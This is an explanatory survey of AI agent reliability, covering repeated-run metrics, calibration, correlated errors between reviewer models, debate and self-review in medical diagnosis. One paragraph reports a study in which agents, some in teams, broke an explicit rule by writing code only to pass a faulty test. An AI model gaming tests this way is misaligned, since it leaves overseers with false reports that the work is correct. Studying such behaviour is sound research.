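Two measures with confusingly similar names describe repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight runs. But the chance of eight straight successes is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. To raise that to 95%, the agent would have to succeed in 99.4% of runs.

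Pass@k is useful in software, where a developer can run an agent several times and keep a program that passes its tests. A bank that sends eight customers' payments can't choose the best of eight attempts, so pass^k is more relevant.

Of the two hypothetical dosing agents from earlier, the one that always fails the same five questions has a pass^8 of 95%, while the one that fails at random has one of about 66%. A tester therefore can't calculate pass^k from average accuracy alone and has to repeat each task.

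### Errors over many steps

The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a single task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and every step has to be right, it completes a 50-step task with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 69 steps, the probability falls below half. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time could take about ten times as many steps before its probability of success fell below half.

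This calculation overstates the problem if the agent catches errors along the way. If it repairs 80% of its wrong steps before they do any damage, only 0.2% of steps cause a failure, and it completes about 90% of the 50-step tasks. The calculation is also too pessimistic if errors cluster in a few hard tasks. An agent that makes no errors on nine tasks out of ten, but gets a tenth of the steps wrong on the other one, still gets 99% of steps right overall and completes about 90% of its tasks.

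In practice, success falls as tasks get longer, but the size of the drop varies widely by model and type of task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs of ten models, whose average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. Three of them, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, still completed at least 79.8% of the very long tasks. Performance on extracting structured data hardly fell.

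Agents often have the information they need to catch an error but don't use it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In another failed run, an agent needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

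Wang and colleagues chose only failed runs, so their figures leave out the cases where an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed. From these figures, we can't estimate how often agents recover or, therefore, how far off the simple calculation is.

### Calibration and discrimination

An inconsistent agent would be easier to use if it could warn people when it was likely to be wrong. To do this, it needs both calibration, which means that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy when averaged over many answers, and discrimination, which is the ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

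Suppose two agents each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Agent A gives every answer a confidence of 80%, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the 20 errors. Agent B gives 80 answers a confidence of 95%, and 76 of them are right. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 20%, and four of those are right. Agent B is also perfectly calibrated, but a person who checks its 20 low-confidence answers will find 16 of its 20 errors. Checking 20 of agent A's answers would find four errors on average.

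The usual score for discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Agent A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and agent B scores about 0.88. An agent can discriminate well even if it is poorly calibrated. If it gives its right answers 99% confidence and its wrong ones 90%, it is far too confident, but the ranking still shows which answers to check.

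Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task. Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, but discrimination has improved much less evenly. Discrimination rose on τ-bench, as the table shows, although the estimate is rough because it is based on only 26 tasks. On GAIA, the most accurate agent gets 79.2% of the questions right but scores only 0.57 for discrimination, while the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.73.

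When an agent's discrimination between its right and wrong answers is poor, anyone who wants to use only its best answers has to discard many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts typical discrimination scores on factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation with a score of 0.71, close to GPT-5.5's result on τ-bench, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers.

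It limits self-critique in the same way, because an agent that can't tell its wrong answers from its right ones can't choose which to revise or hand over. The revision step in the earlier example corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 4% of right ones. If those rates hold for any group of answers, agent B gains 4.6 right answers on average by revising only its 20 doubtful ones. If it revises all 100, it gains only 2.8, because its 80 confident answers are already above the break-even point, so revising them spoils more than it corrects. Agent A has to pick its 20 answers at random, so revising them gains only about 0.6.

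Other signals may be better than a model's stated confidence at showing whether its answer is right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence scored only 0.53 to 0.60 for discrimination, while the probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored 0.63 to 0.75 after adjustment. Users of commercial models often can't see those probabilities, but they can run the model several times and count how often its answers agree. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), agreement and stated confidence were almost equally well calibrated, but agreement was more than twice as good at separating answers with different chances of being right. The comparison is rough because the two signals were measured on somewhat different questions.

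### Whether better models make these gaps unimportant

If agents become accurate enough, it may not matter much that their few remaining errors are unpredictable. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper* that agents acting alone where mistakes are serious would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They note that reliability would reach 100% in about three years if it kept rising in a straight line, but they don't expect it to, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

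The growing length of tasks that agents can complete gives a rough idea of how long it might take to reach much higher success rates. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks agents complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need, has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the chance of failure is constant for each minute of work, each doubling roughly halves the error rate on a task of fixed length. Going from 99% to 99.9% success would then take about 23 months, and going from 99% to 99.999% would take nearly six years. Progress could easily be faster, but a record of completing long tasks half the time is weak evidence about such high success rates. Under the same assumption, an agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

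*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, is the best recent test of the objection. It gave 18 models simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate pass^4 for single questions, and the chance that a model answering each question in a family four times would get all 16 answers right.

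| Model | One run | Four runs of one question | All 16 runs in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

These results support the optimists on consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra gets four straight answers right 97.5% of the time, compared with the 91.5% expected if it were equally likely to fail on every question. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, got all 16 answers right in 83.4% of question families, and the share of families with at least one failure has since more than halved. The best model also does better on a single try than individual human testers, who got 90.8% of the families' original questions right.

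However, a model this consistent mostly makes the same errors each time, so running it again would expose few of them. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on families came from questions that a model failed in all six runs. The high scores also depend on letting the model reason at length. GPT-6.2 Astra's score for all 16 runs drops by 18 to 20 percentage points at the low-effort setting, which a company might choose to save money.

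An error rate of 2.2% is still 22 times the 0.1% maximum that Rabanser and colleagues would accept. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters less when reading contracts than X-rays. But the models answered in a single step without tools, so the test leaves out errors that build up over a long task.

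The test shows how often the newest models express doubt when they are wrong, though it doesn't measure discrimination. Most of the wrong answers gave the reader no warning. A language model read a sample of them and found doubt, or an alternative answer, in 39% of those from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't check the right answers for doubt, so a hedge may not be a sign of error.

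## Using other models as reviewers

The newest models tend to repeat their errors, so running the same model again exposes few of them. Developers therefore often have a second model review the first one's work, or have several models vote or debate. This can work better than self-critique, but only if the reviewer gets the points the first model missed right.

### How much a second model can remove

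Suppose one model drafts answers, another reviews them, and the agent corrects every error the reviewer catches. The remaining error rate is the drafter's error rate multiplied by the chance that the reviewer misses one of the drafter's errors. If 5% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer that misses 10% of those errors leaves 0.5% of answers wrong. If the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the drafter and misses 60% of the errors, 3% of answers are still wrong.

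The reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't show which of these to expect, because the two models' errors may overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for yes-or-no judgements, where two models that are both wrong must agree. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong in this share of cases:

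p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, which is 0.5% if the drafter's error rate is 5% and the reviewer's is 10%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the total rises to about 2.5%, so the reviewer misses about half of the drafter's errors. At worst, the reviewer misses all of them and the error rate stays at 5%.

A reviewer also flags some correct answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and the reviewer misses 10% of the wrong answers and flags 10% of the right ones. It flags 45 wrong answers and 95 right ones. If the drafter revises everything flagged, the break-even rule applies to those 140 answers. A drafter that fixes 60% of the flagged wrong answers and spoils 20% of the flagged right ones corrects 27 and spoils 19. The error rate falls from 5% to 4.2%, compared with 0.5% if the drafter fixed every flagged error and spoiled no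 right answers.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The same comparison for 349 models on a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, gave 42%, compared with 13% at random. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than the random figures suggest.

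Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers. Accurate models also shared more of them, even when they came from different companies. When one model grades another, the grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accurate models agreeing more anyway. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and mistakes grew more alike as accuracy rose. They also found that models used as graders favoured models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama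 model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

Later studies also find that different models' errors overlap strongly. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge, and stronger versions did not remove the correlation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found error correlations of about 0.65 among 15 small models making rough numerical estimates, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

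Stronger models can share fewer errors even if their mistakes are more alike. Suppose a new generation of models cuts the drafter's error rate from 20% to 5%, but the share of those errors that the reviewer misses rises from 40% to 60%. The error rate after review then falls from 8% to 3%. Review is less useful, though, because it removes only 40% of the drafter's errors, down from 60%.

Developers often choose a reviewer from a different model family to avoid shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models that judged the same true and false claims. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type,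 that share rose slightly. The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. On average, the second model in a pair missed about 60% of the more accurate one's errors, as in the pessimistic example above. Extended reasoning, which the researchers switched off, might have exposed more errors.

A developer therefore has to test the particular pair of models on the questions they will face. Even without an answer key, the developer can find some of the errors the models share. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about opposite claims separately, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If two models accept both claims, both have made a mistake. This method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because two models that consistently get the comparison backwards don't contradict themselves.

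### Knight and Leveson's independent programs

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. To make critical systems safer, some had several people write the same program separately, then ran all the versions and took the majority result. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

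Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, and Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, including two tests that eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 tests with shared failures.

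About half of the faults involved more than one program, and some were shared by programs from different universities. Part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. The programmers had worked separately and had varied backgrounds, so the most likely explanation is that some parts of a problem are easy to get wrong. If so, even models trained on entirely different text would share some errors.

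Knight and Leveson studied a single small problem and concluded that writing several versions of a program may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, though they did not conclude that it is useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that testing cannot establish independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. If an agent and its reviewer each failed once in 1,000 cases, and their failures were independent, both would fail on the same case once in a million, and confirming that rate would take several million graded cases.

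### Panels of models

Adding reviewers helps less when their errors are correlated than when they are independent. If the errors of k reviewers have an average correlation of r, the group is worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent reviewers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth 2.2 independent reviewers. By the same formula, adding more models with that correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while the expected number with independent errors was less than one.

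A vote also can't select an answer that no model has given. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares 67 models and measures the share of questions that all of them get wrong, which limits the accuracy of any method that picks among their answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, this share was close to zero when the models chose from a list of options, but clearly above zero when they had to write their own answers. With that many models, at least one will usually pick the right option, if only by chance. Multiple-choice tests can therefore overstate how well panels would work for a diagnosis or a legal argument.

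### Debate and harmful revisions

In a debate, models see each other's answers and may revise their own. Ideally, the system would keep the revisions that fix wrong answers and block those that abandon right ones. Hu points out in *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) that this requires knowing whether the first answer was right, because a revision is harmful exactly when it replaces a right answer.

Hu tested how well such a filter could work, mainly on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, saw a summary of votes in which its peers disagreed with it, and answered again. The best available signals, such as the model's confidence or its internal activations, scored between 0.64 and 0.89 at distinguishing right first answers from wrong ones. The signals were no better at separating harmful from beneficial revisions in seven of eight combinations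 of model and benchmark, and the exception had only 35 revisions. One filter caught about 95% of the harmful revisions but also blocked most of the beneficial ones. A classifier that read the model's written reasons for changing its answer did no better than guessing.

Hu also tried shifting the models' activations along the direction associated with correct answers. With moderate shifts, harmful and beneficial revisions increased or decreased together. Stronger shifts sometimes reduced harmful revisions more, but when they did, they also eliminated many beneficial ones.

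When whole groups revised their answers this way, their final accuracy depended most on their initial answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, groups that started mostly wrong ended with at most 32% accuracy, while those that started mostly right ended with at least 71%. Increasing the group size from 6 agents to 24 didn't help. Groups of different models scored 60% to 66%, while their best member scored 71% to 77% alone. Hu estimates that a filter would need a discrimination score of about 0.96 to prevent the collapse.

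Hu's reasoning is sound, but the limit it sets is not fixed. The filter would improve if the model could better distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, or if it had information from outside. The experiments also tested social pressure more than debate at its best, because the peers gave only votes, with no arguments or evidence. With arguments allowed, a peer could point out that an agent had read last year's accounts, and the agent could then check. A unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a divided one, so developers should be careful not to hide dissent when they summarise other agents' answers.

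Agents can also copy bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code just to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round. Vaid traced the difference to a line given only to the teams, which said that a program would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone received the same line, they broke the rule in 30 of 68 cases.

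### Brilliant's argument about shared blind spots

*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that a model's repeated approval of its own work may mean little. A hidden variable, Z, represents the kinds of question on which both drafter and reviewer tend to fail. The argument assumes that once the answer and Z are known, the reviewer's verdict gives no further information about whether the answer is right. If so, the verdict can't carry more information about correctness than Z does, and the same limit applies to ten verdicts together. An agent that treats ten approvals as independent evidence would become far too confident.

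The proof is valid, but its main assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. It rules out a reviewer that discovers something by checking the answer afresh, as models did on the logic puzzles that Stav and colleagues used. It is also unclear how anyone would measure Z. The April version of *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) concedes that the bound has little empirical force without an independent way to measure it.

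Brilliant cites *Self-Correction Bench* in support. It tested 14 open models that were not trained for long reasoning. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output, although they could correct identical errors in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" reduced these failures by 89.3%. This seems to be evidence against a strict information limit, because "Wait" adds no information about the question, so the models must already have had what they needed to find the error. As with the relabelled errors in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the problem looks more like a tendency not to challenge their own work.

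The preprint also shows, without assuming a hidden variable, that approval from a reviewer that accepts 99% of wrong answers is very weak evidence that an answer is right. If the drafter is right 95% of the time, this approval raises the probability of a right answer to 95.05% at most. Approval from a reviewer that accepts all right answers and only 10% of wrong ones raises it to about 99.5%. Developers can measure how often a reviewer accepts wrong answers by giving it answers they know to be wrong.

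### When a different reviewer helps

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared reviewers on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. Reviews by different models also overlapped less in the errors they found.

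The gain may partly reflect GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer. On the items where Song could make the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found about 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and weaker model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. GPT-5.4 did better on tutorials, while Claude did slightly better on code.

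Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the planted errors. In every set-up, most of the reviewers' findings didn't match any planted error, although some may have been real faults that Song hadn't planted. Reviewers with different training can also raise new false alarms. Some flagged real tools and features as nonexistent, perhaps because their training data didn't cover them.

Mistakes that agents make naturally may be harder to find than planted ones. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, review code that agents had submitted as finished. Half of the versions were wrong, and each had a matching correct version by the same agent. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong versions. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. No model's rejection rate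 was more than 15 percentage points higher for wrong versions than for correct ones.

If a strict reviewer catches 65% of errors and flags 50% of correct answers, then among 1,000 answers with 50 errors, it would flag about 33 wrong answers and 475 correct ones. Its flags would be almost useless. These cases were difficult because the agents had already judged the faulty code to be finished, but they are also the cases in which an agent most needs a reviewer.

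Different training data is therefore a fairly unreliable way to make a reviewer independent of the drafter. Another common approach is to hide the drafter's reasoning, since a reviewer that reads a persuasive explanation may follow it. Song's study scored Claude's reviews of its own work by combining how many errors it found with how many of its findings were correct. Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh session where it saw only the finished work and 27.1% in the session where it had written the work, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewing the work a second time in the same session lowered the score to 21.7%. A fresh session uses few extra resources and may help, but it doesn't give the model any knowledge it lacked.

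Giving agents new information helps more. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the one before. When a request failed hidden tests, they told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try one repair. This raised the share of chains completed from 51% to 59%. In a separate test with two models, one round of feedback naming the failed tests helped about as much as three rounds saying only that something was wrong.

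False alarms did little damage in this setting. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct code at random, about 98% of the repair attempts left it working. The models in Hu's experiments abandoned correct answers much more readily, perhaps because they had nothing to check those answers against, whereas a programming agent can rerun its code.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer needs both a different background and an outside reference. Without a specification, even a model from another company can only compare code with code, so it can't tell whether the program does what the customer wanted. Likewise, in the earlier dosing example, a second model that learned the same wrong figure would approve the dose, while a much weaker model that looked up the label would catch the error.

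## Self-review in medical questions and diagnosis

Exam questions are convenient for testing self-critique in medicine because they come with an answer key. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three sets of questions, MedQA (1,273 from US medical licensing exams), HeadQA (244 from Spanish exams for specialists) and PubMedQA (500 about the findings of published research). The model reasoned step by step and chose an answer. A second prompt then told it to act as a critical reviewer and check its reasoning for factual errors and flaws in logic. If the review found no problems, the answer stood. Otherwise the model revised the answer and reviewed it again, for up to ten rounds. It had no reference works to consult and was not told which answers were wrong.

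| Model | Question set | First answer | After self-review | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MedQA | 87.8% | 88.8% | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o | HeadQA | 91.4% | 90.6% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | PubMedQA | 70.8% | 69.0% | −1.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MedQA | 74.8% | 76.0% | +1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | HeadQA | 79.1% | 79.1% | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | PubMedQA | 71.6% | 69.6% | −2.0 |

These changes are small. GPT-4o got two fewer answers right out of 244 on HeadQA, which could easily be chance, and about 13 more right out of 1,273 on MedQA. Extra rounds didn't help much either. Accuracy mostly settled after a few, although GPT-4o-mini's score on MedQA went up and down from round to round.

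GPT-4o rarely challenged its own work. It accepted over 85% of its first answers on every question set, so it challenged fewer than 75 of its 500 answers on PubMedQA. At least nine of the challenged answers were right, because it had nine fewer correct answers after the review. It therefore challenged fewer than 66 of its 146 wrong answers and approved more than half of them.

High starting accuracy can't explain the losses on PubMedQA, because GPT-4o got the largest share of questions wrong there and its starting accuracy was well below the break-even points of most revision steps described earlier. Zhan and colleagues suggest that MedQA questions take several steps of reasoning, so rechecking may catch a mistake, while errors on PubMedQA may come from misreading the evidence. That would fit the pattern seen on logic puzzles and expert questions, but they didn't test it. Both models are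 also old, and a newer one might well be better at finding its mistakes.

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes that differ in one sentence, which is wrong in one note and right in the other. The model saw each note separately and had to decide whether it contained an error. Random guessing would get both notes right 25% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did worse. The models often gave both notes the same verdict. When a model flagged both, it had usually identified the faulty sentence in the note that contained the error. These models had 3 to 70 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models, but it applies to hospitals that run smaller models on their own machines to keep patient data private.

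Self-critique seems to work a little better when the model critiques something other than its own answer. In Zhang, Liu and Murai's *PubMed Reasoner* (2026), GPT-4o critiques its literature search. It reads the titles and abstracts that the search returned, judges whether the search terms cover the question, and revises the terms. This agent scored 78.3% on PubMedQA, compared with 77.1% for an agent that searched and then reflected on its finished answer, and 75.2% for GPT-4o without a search. A single search with no revision lowered accuracy to 73.3%, probably because it retrieved irrelevant articles.

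### Revising when new evidence arrives

Doctors often revise diagnoses, usually because they have learned something new about the patient. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* by splitting 1,035 cases into pieces and showing them to 11 models one piece at a time. The models saw the question and the answer options at the start and were told not to answer until they had enough information.

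The models gave over 55% of their answers within the first two turns instead of waiting for more evidence, and laboratory results were especially likely to prompt a premature answer. On the MedQA cases, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 76.5% for its first answers to 94.8% by the end of the case, close to the 95.5% it scored when it saw everything at once. Among the commercial models, changes from wrong to right were up to 10.6 times as common as changes from right to wrong. The accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, fell from 36.2% to 29.8% as the evidence came in.

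This is much better than anything Zhan and colleagues found, but the models received new facts at every turn. The test was also somewhat generous, since the case supplied those facts whether or not the model would have asked for them, and the right diagnosis was always among the options.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), which tracks diagnoses from the first clinical round to the third, reports less encouraging results. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of its eight wrong diagnoses but abandoned three of its twelve right ones. GPT-5 Mini corrected three of eight and abandoned seven of ten, so it ended with fewer right diagnoses than it began with. These rates are very rough because there were only about 20 cases per model. Still, the contrast with GPT-5 Mini's performance on the ready-made cases suggests that new evidence helps mainly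 when an agent gets the right evidence and uses it correctly.

### What exam accuracy leaves out

An exam question gives the model a complete history and a short list of possible answers, neither of which a doctor has at the start. Mass General Brigham reports a study in which researchers gave 21 models 29 published cases in stages, from age and symptoms to laboratory results. The models were good at the final diagnosis, but all of them failed more than 80% of the time to produce an adequate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should keep in mind while the cause is still uncertain. If a dangerous condition isn't on that list, nobody may order the test that would reveal it.

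Exams also count every mistake equally, so a model loses as many points for confusing two harmless rashes as for sending home a patient who is having a heart attack. And multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model leaves out something important. A treatment plan can be correct in every line and still omit a necessary blood test.

### Measuring harm in realistic cases

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 100 cases across ten specialties, chosen from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist about a patient. Physicians altered the details to protect patients' privacy but kept the clinical problem. Eight language models then proposed both good and bad actions, which the researchers condensed to 4,249. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 for whether its benefits outweigh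 its harms, and for how serious the harm would be.

A model can therefore fail by recommending something harmful (an error of commission) or by leaving out something the patient needs (an error of omission). An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been among the best models on the benchmark only months earlier, advised going ahead with a slower infusion after preventive medication. Wu and colleagues give this as an example of a weaker answer.

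The July 2026 version of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references. Across these systems, the share of cases with at least one potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Recommending nothing would have led to such an error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. In the first version, which covered 31 models, MedQA scores did not significantly predict safety. Some general benchmarks predicted it better, but still left most of the differences between models unexplained.

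Omissions are harder to catch through self-critique than errors such as a wrong dose, because a missing test leaves nothing in the text for a reviewer to question. A model could check its answer for omissions, but that would help only if it could already identify the test as one the patient needed.

These rates describe the potential harm if a doctor followed the plan and did nothing else, not actual injuries. The cases were harder than most primary care visits, and the automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the model had implied it without stating it. Still, the grader agreed with physicians (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement) about as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.78).

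Wu and colleagues also had models review one another's plans. In the first version, the five best teams of three scored 8 points higher on safety than the five best single models. That comparison overstates the teams' advantage, because the researchers tried many more teams than single models, and the best of a larger group will look better partly by luck. In the later version, teams of frontier models didn't always improve on a single model. When the final reviewer and team size were the same, reviewing another model's plan beat self-review by 2.6 points on average. This fits the evidence that different models' errors only partly overlap. The strength of the final reviewer mattered more than whether it was reviewing its own work.

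Having physicians grade thousands of actions is slow, so some researchers use models instead. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had a small model answer exam questions, then had five models, including that one, score the answers for seven kinds of harm. The panel flagged 13.4% of the MedQA answers as critical, but scores varied widely between models. One gave social harm about twice the panel's average score, and another gave errors of information only 0.4 times the average. Taking the median score limits the influence of one unusual judge, but it doesn't show that the panel would agree with doctors. Models can also make mistakes in simpler grading tasks. In *ROUNDS* (2026), a test of diagnostic revision, GPT-5-mini matched free-text diagnoses to the answer options when simple scoring couldn't, and human raters confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it accepted.

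### Missed emergencies and false alarms in current models

Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) tests whether newer models refer patients who need urgent attention without also referring those who don't. The model reads a summary of what a patient told a general practitioner, with no examination or test results, and may flag one dangerous condition. The table shows results for 640 serious and 260 benign cases.

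| Model | Serious cases missed | Benign cases escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4% | 6.9% |

The newest models miss about as many serious cases as GPT-5.2, so most of the progress since then has been in reducing false alarms, which are still common. Suppose 50 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have something serious. At Claude Opus 5.5's rates, the model would miss about one of the 50 and escalate about 263 of the other 950, so only about one in six of the patients it escalated would have something serious. That may be acceptable if the next step is a cheap blood test, but much less so if it is a hospital visit.

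The patients are synthetic, and AI models, including some in the ranking, wrote the reference answers. The company, which makes clinical software, also excluded cases whose right answer was unclear. In an audit, AI reviewers judged 27% of models' answers to such cases unsafe, compared with 14.8% for the cases the company kept, so the true miss rate on complicated patients is probably higher. The same audit found that the benchmark's original labels were wrong for 37 of 142 cases. The strongest models had lost points mostly on answers that were actually safe. Any measure of harm depends on correct reference answers, which are often disputed in medicine.

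### Checking a diagnosis against guidelines

Clinical guidelines describe which symptoms and test results support a diagnosis, and what a doctor should do next. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, use them to check a diagnosis agent. Their method, GLEAN, estimates the probability that the agent's final diagnosis is right. It works as follows:

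1. Software finds guidelines for the agent's diagnosis by matching keywords in their titles.
2. A language model reads each guideline and each step the agent took, such as examining the abdomen or ordering a scan. It must answer yes or no to whether the step is appropriate and consistent with the guideline. The score for the step is the probability the model assigns to "yes" as a share of the total for "yes" and "no".
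3. GLEAN converts each score to log odds and adds them up, with less weight on early steps, when the agent knew little.
4. A simple statistical model, fitted to 100 runs whose diagnoses are known to be right or wrong, turns the total into a probability.
5. If the result is uncertain, GLEAN consults another guideline for the diagnosis and two for rival diagnoses. Steps that fit a rival equally well then count for less.

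With one guideline and T steps, where sₜ is the score for step t, the total in the third step is

S = Σ 0.5ᵀ⁻ᵗ ln(sₜ / (1 − sₜ))

For example, an agent whose three steps score 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9 gets a total of 0.35 − 0.20 + 2.20, or about 2.3. The low middle score reduces the total, but the high last score outweighs it. With several guidelines, GLEAN keeps both the average and the lowest score for each step.

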